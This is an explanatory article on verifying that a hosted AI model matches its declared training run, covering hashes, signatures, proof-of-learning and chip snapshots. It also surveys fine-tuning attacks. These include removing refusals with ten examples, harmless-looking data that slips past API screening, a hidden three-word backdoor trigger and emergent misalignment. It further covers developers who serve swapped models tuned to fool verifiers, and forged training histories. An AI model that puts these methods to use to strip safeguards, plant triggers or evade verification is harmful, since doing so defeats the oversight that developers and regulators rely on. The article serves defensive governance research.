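# Attesting that a deployed AI model matches its declared training run, and what this does against later fine-tuning

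## What does it mean to attest that a deployed model matches its training run?

Attesting that a deployed AI model matches its training run means giving checkable evidence that the model answering users' requests is the one whose training its developer declared and whose behaviour evaluators tested. Most people use large models remotely. They send a request to a name such as GPT-4o and a company's servers return an answer, so neither the user nor a regulator handles the model file that produced it. A developer can therefore publish a full account of a model's training and a long report of safety tests while its servers run a different model, whether through routine maintenance or deceit.

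The vocabulary comes from cryptography. A prover makes a claim about a model, and a verifier checks it. In Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the prover is a company or state that trains models, and the verifier is a regulator or rival state that wants to know whether the prover followed the rules. A relying party acts on the result, for instance by refusing to use a service whose evidence fails the check. The evidence is an attestation, a signed statement by hardware, software or an institution about what someone trained or what a machine is running.

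### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one operation a great many times: run the model on a batch of data, measure its error, and shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest form of the rule,

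$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t, B_t),$$

where $w_t$ stands for all the weights after step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch of data, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The declared training run is the developer's account of this process: the data, the code, the settings and the amount of computing. A training transcript holds more. It stores the order of the data and copies of the weights at intermediate steps, so that someone else can repeat parts of the run.

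Fine-tuning applies the same rule to a finished model, with relatively little new data. Developers routinely do this to make a model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. In a fine-tuning attack, someone uses it to remove safeguards, add harmful abilities or plant hidden behaviour without the verifier's knowledge. The attacker can write the changes into the main weight file or keep them in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server loads alongside the model.

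Inspecting a model file does not help much in detecting later fine-tuning. Google (2025) described a model as an "uninspectable collection of weights" when announcing a software library for signing models. A fine-tuned file can have the same size, format and name as the original, and contain nothing to mark where the declared run ended and the later training began.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

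Comparing two files is easier than understanding either of them. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. Imagine a toy model whose weight file holds a single number. Sigma Prime's *Proof-of-work in cryptocurrencies* happens to list the hashes of two such inputs:

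| Contents of the file | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b |
| 2 | d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35 |

Changing one weight among billions also produces a hash with no visible relation to the original. A mismatch therefore shows that the files differ, but not by how much. Comparing hashes can't distinguish rounding one weight in its last decimal place from planting a hidden behaviour.

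NIST, the US standards agency, defines a cryptographic hash function by two properties. It is one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, and collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. An intruder who wants to substitute altered weights after the developer has published a hash must match that particular hash, which for SHA-256 takes about $2^{256}$ attempts by blind search. A dishonest developer can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one together and look for any pair with the same hash. That search takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, which is still infeasible. The known practical attacks on SHA-256 work only against weakened versions of it, so a sensible attacker will look for a way around the check instead of attacking the hash.

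A published hash can serve as a commitment. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights in March and shows the weights to an auditor in June, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that the developer has not swapped the file in between. The weights stay secret until June. This secrecy depends on the data being hard to guess. Anyone could recover the toy file above by hashing small numbers until one matched. When a developer commits to something short, such as a single setting, it therefore adds a long random number before hashing and reveals that number later.

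A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets a verifier check one piece of a large file without receiving the rest. Suppose a developer splits its weights into four parts, A, B, C and D. It hashes each part, then hashes the hashes of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and finally hashes those two results into a single root, which it publishes. To prove later that C belongs to the committed file, it sends the verifier C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, so checking one part of a file split into about a million takes 20. This suits an auditor who wants to check a few randomly chosen steps of a training transcript that fills many disks.

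A digital signature adds the signer's identity. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a model package and puts one signature over the whole list. The package can include the weights, the configuration, the datasets and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. A valid signature shows who vouched for those files and that they have not changed since. It does not show how the signer made them, and a dishonest signer can sign a fine-tuned file as easily as the original.

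Someone has to compute the hash from the weights the server actually uses, and a remote user cannot do this. Most of the difficulty in attesting a hosted model comes from this problem. If the server simply sends back the expected hash, it proves nothing, because the hash is public.

### The chain of claims

"The deployed model matches its training run" packs several claims together. Let $W$ be a particular set of weights with hash $h$. Then:

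1. Training: the declared run produced $W$.
2. Evaluation: the evaluators tested $W$.
3. Serving: the servers behind the public name use $W$ to answer requests.
4. Exclusivity: they use nothing else to answer requests.

Each piece of evidence has to refer to the same hash $h$ for the claims to form a chain. The evidence comes from different places and times, and a verifier can have good evidence for some claims and none for others. *PAL*M* (2026), a framework for attesting properties of large generative models, defines separate measurements for training, for later modifications such as fine-tuning, for evaluation, and for a single answer to a user. The measurement for a modification records both the original model and the modified one, so a declared fine-tune can extend the chain from the old hash to the new one.

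Without evidence for training, a verifier may be able to identify the weights but not know where they came from. It cannot tell whether the developer kept to a compute limit or excluded the data it promised to exclude. Safety tests also become less reliable, because someone may have trained the model to show a behaviour only in response to a trigger that the tests don't include. If the evidence for evaluation is missing instead, the verifier knows where the served weights came from, but the safety report may describe an earlier or more cautious version of the model.

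The serving claim fails most visibly. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits any safety claim about a hosted model into two assertions: that some configuration passed an evaluation, and that later users are getting that same configuration. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o much more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. When reports emerged in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could produce sexualised images of minors, regulators in several jurisdictions acted, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had deployed as a fix.

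A version label does not establish that a deployed model matches its training run. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of a configuration code that OpenAI attaches to its answers, across six model names and two months. They found that no name, not even a dated "snapshot", kept a code stable enough for an outsider to link a safety claim to one model. A changed code does not necessarily mean that the weights changed, since the configuration also includes hardware and serving software. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) also looked at other companies and found that no provider in its sample published enough for an outsider to link a safety claim to one model.

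Exclusivity is harder to establish than serving because it requires evidence about every server or every answer, whereas one honest server is enough to show that a company serves $W$ somewhere. If 990 of a company's 1,000 servers produce valid attestations, the verifier has learned nothing about the other ten, which the developer could use to give certain customers a fine-tuned model. Exclusivity can also fail without any intent to deceive, since companies commonly test a new version on some users or run different versions in different countries.

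### How Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar stated the problem

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) stated the problem early and plainly. It proposed a public data trust that would collect text and images from the internet and license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue. The trust would have little bargaining power if developers could secretly add their own data, so it would have to verify that the developer trained on the trust's data, that it trained on no other data, and that the model it deploys is the one the trust verified.

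They include the last item because the other two checks leave a loophole. A developer could train a model entirely on the trust's data, pass every inspection, then secretly train the model further on data the developer had scraped and deploy the result. The inspected run would be genuine, but it would not be the deployed model's whole training history.

Chan and colleagues offered two remedies. If the developer rents its computers, the trust can give the compute provider the hash of the verified weights. The provider checks the weights the developer wants to deploy against this hash. If they don't match, the provider refuses to run them and notifies the trust, which can start regulatory action. This remedy assumes the provider is honest. It also supports the serving claim far better than the exclusivity claim, because the developer could run its altered model with a different provider or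 on its own machines.

If a developer uses its own hardware, the trust would resort to querying the deployed model. It would keep a copy of the verified weights, send the same secret set of unusual inputs to its copy and the deployed service, and check that the two assign nearly the same probabilities to possible outputs. Developers sometimes add noise or watermarks to outputs to stop others from copying a model. The trust would ask those developers to disclose their method.

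Both remedies need someone other than the developer to hold either the final weights or a trustworthy hash of them. If only the developer has the weights, Chan and colleagues conceded, "there seems to be little the data trust can do". This limitation is serious because leading developers guard their weights closely and would prefer to be the only ones holding them. Much later work tries to overcome it, for example with secure enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs. Secure enclaves are hardware-isolated computing environments that can report which code they loaded, using a key built into the chip to sign the report. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described the use of such proofs to match served weights with audited ones as preliminary.

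*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which appeared in the same month, raised a similar worry. It asked how people who receive a model's predictions could know that they came from the audited model, and suggested a public registry of models and audits to check against. Chan and colleagues went further by tying the question to the training run and identifying further training as the way to cheat.

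### Who does the fine-tuning, and what preventing it could mean

An attestation is only evidence, so whether it prevents a fine-tuning attack depends on who acts on it and what they control. Prevention can mean blocking the altered model from running or reaching users, detecting it once it runs, or deterring the attacker through the risk of discovery. How much of this is possible depends on the attacker's access.

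The first case is a developer that declares one model and serves another. It holds the weights and the signing key, and often runs the servers too, so its own signature is very weak evidence that it is serving the declared model. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a careful developer of this kind, which tunes the new model to give the old model's answers to questions a verifier is likely to ask. Blocking the swap requires an outside party that controls something the developer needs, such as a compute provider that refuses to start unapproved weights. Otherwise the verifier has to rely on detection and deterrence. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a prover that will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant, which is reasonable for a large company with a reputation and a regulator. Roughly, such a developer stays honest when $pC > G$, where $p$ is the chance of discovery, $C$ the penalty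 if caught and $G$ the gain from cheating. An imperfect check can therefore be enough if the penalty is heavy.

An operator or insider who alters the weights is in a weaker position, because here the developer is honest and wants the check to succeed. Google describes how a model passes from the team that trains it to a team that fine-tunes it, then to the people who build it into an application. These groups may be in different companies, and a malicious employee or an intruder could tamper with the model at each handover. A check can realistically block the altered weights in this case. In the system that *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents, a loader compares the downloaded weights with expected hashes before the serving program may load them. Those hashes sit inside a software image that the hardware attests, so an insider who edited them to match the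 altered weights would change the image and reveal the edit. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) puts a similar gate earlier, where a model enters a company's trusted systems. The gate checks the available signatures and records of origin, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. Neither defence helps if the insider alters the weights before anyone hashes or signs them. Google states the same limit for its own scheme, which assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

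A customer of a fine-tuning service changes the model with permission. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on them and hosts the result, usually without handing over the weights. Comparing the result with the original hash can't identify harmful changes, because harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights. If the service stores the customer's changes in a separate adapter, the main file may still match the original hash while the model behaves differently. Attestation can provide a reliable record of which customer's data produced which model from which starting point. The provider has to block harmful models itself, which it can do by screening the data or testing the new model before serving it. A record that leads back to an identifiable account may also deter some customers, but probably not one who signed up under a false name.

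Attestation is least effective against an outsider with a copy of the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. The outsider can fine-tune and run the model on private hardware and has no reason to prove anything about it. Shavit wrote that chip monitoring could not cover small-scale fine-tuning or copied weights, and that enforcing rules there would mean policing people's personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". A relying party can still protect itself by refusing to deal with any model that lacks an attestation, but this does not help the victims of someone who uses the model at home.

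Deterrence is weak here too. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, observe that it fails against terrorist groups indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. They propose chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and a built-in processor that can enforce rules as well as verify claims. Such chips could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the device, so that only approved devices could decrypt and run them, with the intended safeguards in place. A stolen file would then be useless to the outsider. However, the weights must be encrypted before the theft, and this doesn't help with a model whose weights are already public.

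## How much can fine-tuning change a model, and how little does it take?

A few minutes of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and sometimes changes the model's behaviour on subjects the new data doesn't cover. A verifier therefore can't assume that a small change to a model's weights changes its behaviour only slightly. Giving a model knowledge or skill it lacks takes more data and effort, though still very little compared with the original training.

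### Undoing safety training

After pre-training a model on a huge body of text, developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still refuse after fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public. They trained each model on up to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then gave it 330 other harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmful-answer rate was the share that scored 5.

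| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates on Llama 2. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become willing to answer harmful requests in general. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training changes a model only fairly superficially.

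Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models less safe, but to a smaller degree. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmful-answer rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama 2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. An honest customer can therefore produce an unsafe model without knowing it, and a safety report on the original model is weak evidence that a fine-tuned version is safe, even if the fine-tuning is openly declared.

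Newer models are no more resistant to tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. In a smaller trial, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 with an adapter trained on 64 harmful examples.

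It is less clear how well removing refusals works on the largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes it as uncertain at frontier scale and often damaging to the model. But OpenAI had little trouble removing refusals from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before the release, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions.

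### Attacks through commercial services

According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers of fine-tuning services run classifiers over the uploaded data and reject a dataset if too much of it looks harmful. In 2023 this screening was lax, and OpenAI's service accepted all 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. OpenAI's screening later became much stricter. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejects an entire job if it flags a single example, and that its filters blocked the researchers' early attempts to jailbreak GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

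Harmless-looking data can produce a harmful model. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but encouraged obedience. Fine-tuning on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of them. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, also got harmless-looking data past OpenAI's detection. An attacker may not need to write any examples, since *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that unusual samples picked from ordinary datasets can also make a model unsafe.

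Adding more layers of defence has not solved the problem. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on GPT-4 that defeated data screening, safety examples mixed into the training, tests of the finished model and classifiers on its answers. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that the strongest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning all lost their safeguards, and that as few as ten harmful examples could remove refusals almost entirely. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the vulnerable models. Today's services may do better, because those three models are now old and a company can tighten its screening at any time. But companies still have to predict a model's behaviour from its training data, which nobody can do reliably.

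Testing the finished model before serving it avoids that problem, but the test can miss behavior that appears only with a hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless three specific words followed them. Its harmful-answer rate was 63.3% with the words and 4.2% without them, which is close to the original model's 1.8%. A tester who had to guess three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would face about $10^{14}$ combinations.

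Attestation has an advantage over testing here. If someone planted the trigger after the developer hashed the reference copy, a hash check on the served weights would reveal the change even if the verifier never suspected a trigger.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects far from the new data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two datasets had almost the same text and differed only in implied intent, so the models must have learned something other than the code itself.

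*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment and lost refusals as separate failures. A model without refusals helps users who ask for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned model can misbehave when nobody has asked it to. The effect appears across model families and sizes, and even adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible kind, can produce it. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix $M$ into

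$$M' = M + ab^{\top},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are single columns of numbers. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, this means 16,384 new numbers beside 67 million old ones. As with any adapter, the main file's hash can stay the same.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that the model already had before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. This suggests that fine-tuning activates a persona the model could already adopt. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which found that the model's internal activity before the narrow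 fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. The percentages depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask, so 27.7% can't be used to estimate how often a fine-tuned model misbehaves in ordinary use. An evaluator who tests a coding fine-tune only on coding tasks, for example, could miss the effect completely.

### Defences built into the model

Some researchers try to make the weights themselves resist fine-tuning. One group of methods is applied after pre-training, for example by training the model against simulated attacks. Their inventors often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compared these reports with other teams' tests and put the state of the art at several hundred steps, or weight updates.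 Standard safety training fails within dozens of steps.

Hossain and colleagues tested several such defences and found that none withstood a full-strength attack while keeping the model useful. TAR did the most to limit the worst attack, lowering the harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Defences did better when the attack had at most 64 steps and only 2% of its data was harmful. With these limits, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of one attacked model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore be useful to a fine-tuning service, which could limit the number of steps and screen out most of the harmful data, but they offer little against someone who has the weights and can train for as long as they like.

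Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training works considerably better than adding defences afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing texts related to biological threats from the data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after pre-training could withstand. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities. However, the filtered models could still use a scientific paper included in the prompt, and no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

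Ten thousand steps can also be inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. They ran a similar experiment on protein sequence models, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for under $80 even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might become an obstacle in much larger models.

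*DETER* (2026) goes beyond filtering by training against the unwanted subject during pre-training. In its largest model, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this, compared with 0.10 million to undo filtering alone. Both numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments are hard to compare. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* used exam-style questions about biology and models trained on about 26 times as much pre-training data.

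It is also unclear what resistance to fine-tuning measures. In part of a language model, two sets of weights affect the answers only through their product, so multiplying one by 8 and dividing the other by 8 leaves the answers unchanged but alters how quickly the model learns from new data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rescaled the weights of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, which then learned the forbidden material more slowly than the filtered one. The filtered model's resistance may therefore come partly from the scale of its weights rather than from missing knowledge, although the result covers only certain attacks and limited training.

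### The compute comparison

A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens the model learns from. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

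$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{18},$$

or one part in 1.5 million. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an hour on an H100, a common AI chip, costs $4 and that the chip runs at about a third of its top speed. At those rates the original training would take about 5 million chip-hours and cost $21 million. The fine-tuning would take three and a half chip-hours and cost $14. Ten million tokens is generous, too, when ten short examples can be enough to remove refusals.

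The same rule puts the pre-training filters in perspective:

| Model | Pre-training operations | Fine-tuning operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, example above | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 to 1,500,000 |
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion weights (O'Brien and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 to 1,800 |
| Filtered protein model, 3 billion weights (Maiwald and colleagues) | 5.7 × 10²¹ | at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 to 240 |

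Restoring the missing knowledge took a far larger share of the original compute than the fine-tuning in the example did, but in each case the fine-tuning used less than half a percent of the total.

Rules based on training compute miss changes of this size. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above $10^{26}$. Both thresholds apply to total training compute. In the example above, fine-tuning raises the total from $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ to about $6.3000042 \times 10^{24}$, so the model stays below the EU line. To cross it, the developer would have to train on almost 9 trillion more tokens. A model already over the line keeps the same legal status after someone fine-tunes it to stop refusing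 requests.

Lawmakers could set a lower threshold for later changes, but one low enough to catch this job would also cover anyone who used a single chip for an afternoon. The EU's separate threshold for modified models is far too high to catch it, and it is uncertain whether chips could reliably log such small jobs. The amount of computing also doesn't distinguish a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one. Compute thresholds are based on the idea that more training makes a model more capable and therefore more dangerous, but fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by changing how it uses abilities it already has.

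### Removing refusals and adding abilities

How much a model can help with a dangerous task depends roughly on how accurate its answers would be and how often it answers instead of refusing. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 95% of them. A user then gets correct answers to about 3%. If fine-tuning removes the refusals, the figure rises to 60%, even though the model has learned nothing new. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) lets researchers measure this difference. It strips a model's safeguards using 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

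The most thorough public attempt to add abilities as well is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They trained the model on biology problems with a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. The released model scored zero on long written questions about creating biological threats because it always refused to answer. After training, it scored above the human expert baseline. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the gains in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of the browser. Hacking ability hardly improved, because the original model had never refused those tasks and its mistakes came mostly from general weaknesses such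 as poor time management.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release.

Fine-tuning may be able to add more than these results show. The training sets were fairly small, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the texts OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training might have brought further gains. Good data can also greatly improve a particular skill. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* mentions that fine-tuning GPT-4o on expert demonstrations gave it what was then a record score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. An attacker who wants to add an ability needs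 data of that quality, which for dangerous subjects may be harder to get than computing power.

Attestation therefore protects refusals and limits on knowledge in different ways. Refusals can disappear after a handful of weight updates, so a verifier who relies on them needs evidence that the server uses exactly the tested weights, with no adapter added. Once someone alters the model, earlier refusal tests are very little evidence of how it will behave. Evidence about the training run stays useful for longer. If a verifier can confirm that the developer filtered certain knowledge out of the training data, a stolen or altered copy will still lack that knowledge until someone trains it in. Capability tests on a version without refusals also show roughly what an attacker could get from the model by removing them. Neither kind of evidence accounts for a model looking up the missing knowledge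 with a search tool, which requires no change to the weights.

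## How can a set of weights be tied to a declared training run?

Finished weights contain no readable record of how they were trained, so a developer has to collect that evidence during training. The developer can save enough of the run for a verifier to repeat parts of it, train on a platform that signs a record of what happened, or produce a cryptographic proof that the computation followed the declared procedure.

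The most direct check is to run the declared training again and compare the resulting weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The comparison would also be inconclusive, because small rounding differences build up over a long run, so two runs with the same data and settings can end in very different weights.

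### Proof of learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only selected parts of a training run to check it. The method was meant partly to expose model theft. If two parties claim the same model, the real developer can produce a history of its training, and faking such a history should take a thief at least as much work as training the model honestly. A regulator can use the same records to check a declared training run.

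The prover saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, every $k$ steps. It also records which examples went into each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the step size. Many optimisers, such as Adam, adjust each update using running averages of earlier ones. Shavit notes that the prover must save this optimiser state too, since the verifier needs it to restart training from a checkpoint. The prover encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. If the data is confidential, the prover can hold it back until the verifier asks for particular examples. The hashes stop the prover from making up suitable data in the meantime.

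The verifier then works through the record:

1. It checks the starting weights. Developers normally draw these at random from a known distribution, and a statistical test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) shows whether the numbers in each layer fit it. If the prover started from an existing model, it has to supply a proof for that model as well.
2. It chooses segments to repeat. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, it picks the $Q$ pairs of neighbouring checkpoints that lie furthest apart. Honest updates tend to be small, so large jumps are more suspicious.
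3. It loads the first checkpoint of a chosen pair, $W_t$, and trains for $k$ steps with the recorded data and settings. The result is $W'_{t+k}$.
4. It compares this result with the prover's own next checkpoint, $W_{t+k}$, and accepts the segment if

$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

The test of the starting weights stops a thief from fine-tuning a stolen model for a few steps and claiming that the training started from lucky random weights. Jia and colleagues tried the test on two image classifiers. The larger one failed after a single training step and the smaller one after about seven, so a finished model would not pass as a random start. A declared fine-tune therefore needs an unbroken series of proofs going back to random weights. Requiring more proofs also makes an honest developer more likely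 to fail. If each of four proofs passes 95% of the time, all four pass only 81% of the time.

The two classifiers trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. If the prover saves a checkpoint every 39 steps and the verifier repeats one segment per epoch, the verifier repeats a tenth of the training. It still has to see nearly all the data, because each epoch puts different examples into the chosen segment. The expected share of the data is

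$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^E,$$

where $S$ is the number of steps in an epoch and $E$ the number of epochs. Here it comes to more than 99.9%. For a language model that goes through its data only once, it would be 10%.

The tolerance has to be larger than the noise from repeating a segment but far smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller classifier, repeating one step gave an error of 0.001 times that distance. Repeating the whole run gave an error of 0.955 times that distance, so the replay was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model. A verifier therefore has to work with fairly short segments. One checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, was enough to keep the error well below 1.

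### Forged histories

Jia and colleagues argued from experiments and partial analysis that forging a history takes at least as much computation as training, but the argument did not hold up. A year later, all seven of them co-authored a follow-up study, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The study found that an earlier attack by another group worked only when the verifier chose loose settings. It then presented new forgeries that worked under a range of settings and took a fraction of the computation the earlier attack needed.

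In the published attacks, a forger can hide false steps within the tolerance, or exploit a predictable rule for choosing segments to steer the verifier towards genuine ones. It can also pick starting weights that look random but suit its purpose, or manufacture data that pushes the weights in the direction it wants.

Closely spaced checkpoints make forgery harder, and so does a tolerance that scales with the size of each update. Fang and colleagues reported that a scaled tolerance stopped every attack known at the time. They could not show that it was the best possible tolerance, because nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training. Proving that forgery must take a lot of computation is also difficult, because it is an open question in learning theory whether someone who already knows the final weights can find a valid path to them with less computation than training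 requires.

### Snapshots from the chips

A regulator faces a harder problem than a judge in a theft case, because a developer that has broken a rule knows its model's true history and may spend more than the original training cost to forge a cleaner one. Shavit considers a developer willing to spend twice that cost.

Shavit's scheme therefore adds evidence from the chips. At random moments, software built into a chip copies the weights from the chip's memory and records their hash. The developer must later produce a training transcript that accounts for each recorded snapshot the verifier finds. A large model is spread across many chips, so a snapshot holds only a fragment of it, but a fragment with millions of numbers is enough to identify a run. The developer also commits to its data and settings before training, and the chip logs this commitment. To forge a transcript, the developer would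 have to commit to fake data and settings that lead to the recorded weights, before anyone knew what those weights would be.

To keep its model and data confidential, the developer can first give the verifier only hashes of the transcript, then reveal the contents inside a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, so a developer preparing a forgery can't know every test it must pass. Shavit compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

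Shavit left open the problem of reliably detecting forged transcripts. The snapshots also work much better for large runs than for fine-tuning. An inspector who samples enough chips can expect to find a trace of a run that lasted months, but a short fine-tuning job may finish before any chip records a snapshot.

### Checking the training data

To address forged transcripts, Choi and colleagues asked for stricter evidence, which they call a proof of training data. It should show the verifier which data produced the weights, not only that someone did enough training to produce them.

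Their main test uses the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. They define its memorisation of a text $x$ as

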